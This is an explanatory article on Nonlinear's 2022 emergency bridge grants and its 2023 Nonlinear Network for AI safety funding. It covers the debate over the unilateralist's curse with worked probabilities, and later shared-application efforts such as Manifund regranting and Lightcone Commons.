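Superlinear needed donors to add money to its prizes. The Network grew out of an emergency in which donors already wanted to give, and Nonlinear could show them people who needed money within days.

### The emergency fund

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its Future Fund could no longer pay the grants it had promised. The fund had launched publicly only in late February that year (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, later put the fund's spending at about $100 million over six months.

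On 13 November, Nonlinear offered the stranded grantees bridge grants, small sums to support them until they found a longer-term funder. They could request anything under $10,000 on a form that took less than ten minutes. The money would come from Nonlinear's non-FTX funds, its founders, and donors who were earning to give, taking well-paid work in order to donate much of the income. About a month later, an intern who worked on the fund commented on the announcement that Nonlinear had received about 40 applications and approved roughly ten of the most urgent. About eight applicants had needed an answer within a week, and one in under three days. Nonlinear gave priority to people in personal financial trouble and to work that would otherwise stop.

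Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put Nonlinear in touch with a few dozen people who wanted to help. If an applicant consented, Nonlinear added the application to an online database that around 30 donors could read, and the donors discussed the applications in a shared chat. Some donors, including Alexander, looked at Nonlinear's recommendations and then let Nonlinear decide for them, while others made their own decisions.

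Nonlinear estimated that the group gave out roughly $500,000. It thought that sharing the applications had possibly helped it find funding for four times as many people, and raise ten times as much money in total, as it would have otherwise.

The second estimate looks high. If sharing multiplied the donations by ten, Nonlinear would have given only about $50,000 alone. But the intern recalled that Woods was already talking about six figures when she planned the fund, even though she expected the founders to pay for the grants themselves and did not know whether anyone else would contribute. If the founders would have given $100,000, sharing multiplied the money by five. The $500,000 also doesn't match the first month's numbers, since 40 grants of under $10,000 come to less than $400,000 even if every applicant got one. Either more people applied later or some donors gave more than the advertised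 limit.

Even a fivefold increase would be impressive, but the circumstances were unusual. The donors were responding to a crisis, and the applicants, unlike those in an open round, had already persuaded the Future Fund that their work was worth funding.

### How the Network worked

Nonlinear opened the Network on 12 April 2023 to try the same thing without a crisis. Anyone with a project relevant to AI safety could apply, including people who wanted to retrain or to do non-technical work such as forecasting. Applicants could reuse an application they had already sent to another EA funder, even if that funder hadn't replied yet. They could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to several million. Nonlinear moved the deadline from 17 May to 24 May because the first date clashed with the paper deadline for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

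Donors applied separately to join. After the deadline, they would see a database of applications matching their interests, such as interpretability (research into how AI models work internally). A donor who liked a project could contact the applicant directly or ask Nonlinear to help. Donors didn't have to reply to the others, which spared them the awkwardness of rejecting people and applicants the dozens of rejections.

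The Network shared each application with many funders, who kept their own money and each decided alone what to fund. Nonlinear did not choose who got funded. In a pooled fund, by contrast, one committee spends several donors' money, so an applicant gets a single decision.

Woods and colleagues advertised more than 30 funders in the title of the LessWrong version of their launch post and about 50 in the EA Forum version, probably because Nonlinear updated the number as people joined. Neither figure shows how many of those funders gave anything.

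### Could more funders do more harm?

Woods also advertised the Network on Facebook, where several professional grantmakers replied. A participant called Akash reposted part of the argument in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*.

Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, thought the Network invited the unilateralist's curse, since people with a harmful project will eventually find a willing funder if they apply to enough of them. In her experience, a substantial fraction of the longtermist projects that funders rejected, though far from all, seemed likely to do harm rather than just too little good. Another commenter worried that vague campaigns to slow AI development might provoke opposition and make better campaigns less likely to succeed later.

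This risk grows quickly with the number of funders. Suppose each funder has a 2% chance of backing a particular harmful project, and that they all decide independently. The chance that all 30 refuse is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%, so there is a 45% chance that at least one says yes. With 50 funders, that chance rises to 64%. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one does so is 96% with 30 funders and more than 99% with 50.

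| | 1 funder | 30 funders | 50 funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful project finds at least one backer | 2% | 45% | 64% |
| Good project finds at least one backer | 10% | 96% | over 99% |
| Harmful project finds at least two | – | 12% | 26% |
| Good project finds at least two | – | 82% | 97% |

A single funder is five times as likely to back the good project as the harmful one. With 50 funders, the good project is only about one and a half times as likely to be funded. Most of the benefit comes from the first 30 funders, and going from 30 to 50 adds less than four percentage points to the good project's chances but 18 to the harmful one's. The danger is greatest for cheap projects, because one enthusiastic funder can be enough for someone who needs $5,000, while someone who needs $1 million usually has to convince several.

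Woods replied that the donors "were giving anyways" and that the Network would only give them better options. This is hard to reconcile with Nonlinear's belief that sharing applications had increased donations tenfold, since new money can pay for bad projects as well as good ones. Nonlinear added on the EA Forum that if somebody funded a bad idea, readers there would criticize it harshly. But the money would already have been paid out, and a commenter on Akash's post thought small projects were unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

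Her better answer was that Nonlinear would probably set up channels where funders could discuss applicants. A donor deciding alone can't tell that ten others have rejected a project as dangerous, but might find out in a shared channel. The lower half of the table gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If each donor waited for a second one to agree before funding a project, then with 30 funders a harmful project would find support 12% of the time instead of 45%, while a good one would still succeed 82% of the time. With 50 funders and the same rule, the good project would succeed as often as it did with 30 funders and no rule, and the harmful one would succeed 26% of the time.

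However, discussion makes the funders' judgements less independent. One confident critic could put everybody off a good project, and if all 50 followed the same person, the Network would work like a single funder. Woods praised "a ton of uncorrelated minds" in the same discussion. Independent judgement gives many chances of funding to good but unusual projects, and equally to harmful ones.

### Why funders keep their doubts to themselves

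Several people replying to Akash's post doubted that funders would share their concerns with each other. Negative feedback is often about the person, because a good idea may come from an applicant who is untrustworthy or likely to bungle it so badly that nobody else can try. When dozens of donors can read such a comment, it may well get back to the applicant, so the critic may make an enemy and gains nothing from writing it.

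One commenter explained that grantmakers may also reject an application before they know whether the project is harmful or merely weak. Their estimate of its value becomes more precise as they study it, and it makes sense to stop once they are sure it falls below the standard for a grant. To warn others responsibly, they would have to keep investigating a project they had already rejected and then write up their reasons. This also explains how Zabel could be confident that many applications were harmful without being able to say which ones.

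The commenter instead proposed that a panel of three randomly chosen funders screen each application, and that Nonlinear withhold it from the rest if all three thought it harmful. Such a panel would block a project 51% of the time if 80% of funders considered it harmful, and less than 3% of the time if 30% did. It would therefore rarely block a project that most funders liked, but would miss about half of the bad ones unless split votes went to a second panel, which the commenter also suggested. Another option was for funders to rate applications anonymously and for Nonlinear to remove those with enough bad ratings, though a reckless donor might fund a project before it was removed.

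Another commenter wanted to keep risky applications away from donors who were as willing to take risks as entrepreneurs. They suggested that a trusted third party keep a record of rejections, so that a cautious funder could ask to speak to whoever had turned a project down. This would protect privacy better than a shared channel, but only careful donors would use it, and Zabel was worried about the others.

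Two participants distrusted the whole argument because they thought people had used it to concentrate decisions in a small group with a poor record. One of them cited Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as an example of harm done by a central funder. Woods similarly said that large funders also miss dangers. This is a fair objection to giving one organisation a veto, but it does not show that fifty smaller donors would be more careful.

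### Did good projects lack money?

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, questioned whether the Network was necessary. He asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get money in the previous year. He thought existing funders were already supporting so many projects that much of what they rejected looked harmful or had little potential.

Woods answered that projects most commonly got only part of the money they needed. She compared funding AI safety to investing in start-ups, where even the best investors miss good companies. She expected charitable funders to do worse, because they can't look back years later and see whether a project made a profit. A funder's judgement might depend on their background, their values, or whether they were hungry when they read the application.

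Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for EA Funds, also disagreed with Parikh. He listed uses for more money, including another organisation to test AI models for dangerous abilities and salaries of about $150,000 for independent researchers. He said the standard for grants had risen within a year, so funders were rejecting projects that he was confident were good and that they would previously have supported. He argued that if EA had $10 billion and ten years before advanced AI arrived, it could reasonably spend $1 billion a year. He guessed it was spending $100 million to $200 million a year.

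Evidence from one of Parikh's own funds gives some support to Larsen's view. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), a report on its grants, its managers wrote that they had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants above their standard, because they were unsure how much money they would have. Experienced evaluators wanted to support these projects, but the Network's donors might not have picked the same ones.

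Akash thought the argument about standards missed a larger problem, that many people never apply. He had heard others dismiss the Future Fund's grants through regrantors because the Long-Term Future Fund would have made them anyway, but often the recipient would never have thought to ask. Nonlinear's launch post similarly encouraged people to apply because several large EA funders accepted more than half of their applications. If that was right and the funders' decisions were independent, someone who applied to three of them would have had a better than 87% chance of at least one grant. In that case, the Network would have helped mainly by offering an easy form and some encouragement, and its long list of funders would have mattered much less.

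### Duplicated work and waiting for someone else

A reader of the launch post worried that applying to many funders at once would use up more of grantmakers' scarce time. If 50 donors each spent half an hour on one application, that would take 25 hours in total. Sorting applications by interest would reduce this, as would shared notes if anyone wrote them.

The same reader thought funders might hold back because they expected somebody else to pay. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and it makes good projects less likely to be funded than the table suggests. Suppose each funder values a project at twice its cost but would rather another funder paid. In the symmetrical equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their behaviour, two funders each hold back half the time, so the project gets nothing 25% of the time. With 30 funders who can't see each other's plans, each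 holds back so often that the project gets nothing 49% of the time. Donors can avoid this by telling each other what they intend to fund, which is easier than sharing criticism because applicants don't mind hearing that they are about to get a grant.

### What became of it

Nonlinear appears never to have published how many people applied to the Network, how many received money, or how much they received. The Foresight Institute, which supports research on emerging technologies, hosted an undated talk by Woods. In its summary of the talk, the institute calls the first round successful but gives no figures, and it wrongly describes the Network as its own initiative. Nonlinear's tax filings can't supply these figures, because donors could pay applicants directly.

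The only applicant whose experience is on public record is a Stanford student who had founded an AI safety group there. Manifold Markets, the forecasting company from which Manifund grew, published notes of a call with him about a possible grant. He had chosen the Network because the form looked simple, the deadline came at the right time, and he wanted to reach more kinds of funders. Working out the budget took less than an hour. This supports Nonlinear's claim that it had made applying easier, but he was hardly an outsider, since he already had a grant from Open Philanthropy for his student group. The notes do not show whether he got money for his research. They seem to date from about July 2023, six weeks after the deadline, and are the last sign of the Network in use that can be roughly dated.

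In the Foresight talk, Woods described plans for later rounds with matching and quadratic funding. In quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up a project's donations to a total calculated by adding the square roots of the individual donations and squaring the sum, which rewards broad support. If one donor gives $10,000, the total is $10,000, so the sponsor adds nothing. If four donors give $2,500 each, the square roots add up to 200, the total is $40,000, and the sponsor adds $30,000, or less if the money runs short. This would have suited the Network well, because a project with only one donor would have attracted no extra money. There is no sign that a second round took place, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of organisations that pay for AI safety work, does not list Nonlinear.

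### Later ways of sharing the work

Other organisations kept working on the same problems. Manifund opened its first regranting round in 2023, with about $2 million and 14 regrantors. Regranting, which Drew Spartz had also planned for Superlinear, spares donors the work of reading applications. Under the 2025 rules, Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000 and let them make grants alone, and the money sometimes arrived in less than a week. This creates a considerable risk of the unilateralist's curse, in which one regrantor funds a project that most others would consider harmful. But Manifund checks each grant before paying it, and regrantors publish their reasons under their own names, so a careless grant could hurt their reputation and their budget for the next year.

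Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Its best example of success is the $143,000 that regrantors gave in 2023 to Timaeus, a new AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation and won a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if the early support had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total. This suggests that the regrantors spotted a group other funders would value, but it doesn't show how much the group has reduced the risk from AI.

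*We're building grantmaking.ai*, about a newer platform, describes nearly the same problems as Nonlinear did in 2023: donors struggle to find projects, each donor investigates the same applicant from scratch, and applicants give the same answers on form after form. The platform is a public database where reviewers and other users comment on projects. Its team tested it in 2026 with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, and Manifund let applicants import an existing proposal with one click.

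The closest successor to the Network is Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026. It imports recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Its funders were expected to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due by 23 October. As in the Network, funders keep control of their money, but software divides the cost when several of them want to support the same project. Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and wants a project to have up to $100,000, and another is giving away $1 million and wants it to have up to $150,000. Neither gains much by waiting for the other, because they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets. The larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000, plus the remaining $50,000 alone.

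Lightcone Commons does less about harmful projects. No funder can veto another's grant, though funders can read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Paid evaluators, including Parikh, write these evaluations, which partly solves the problem that nobody has time to explain a rejection. But an evaluator earns 2% of the grants people make on their recommendation and nothing for warning against a bad one.

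The largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also begun to share applications. Applicants to one of its AI programmes can let it show their materials to more than 20 other philanthropists. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders spent on AI safety in 2025, compared with Manifund's $6 million, though these estimates are rough and partly overlap.
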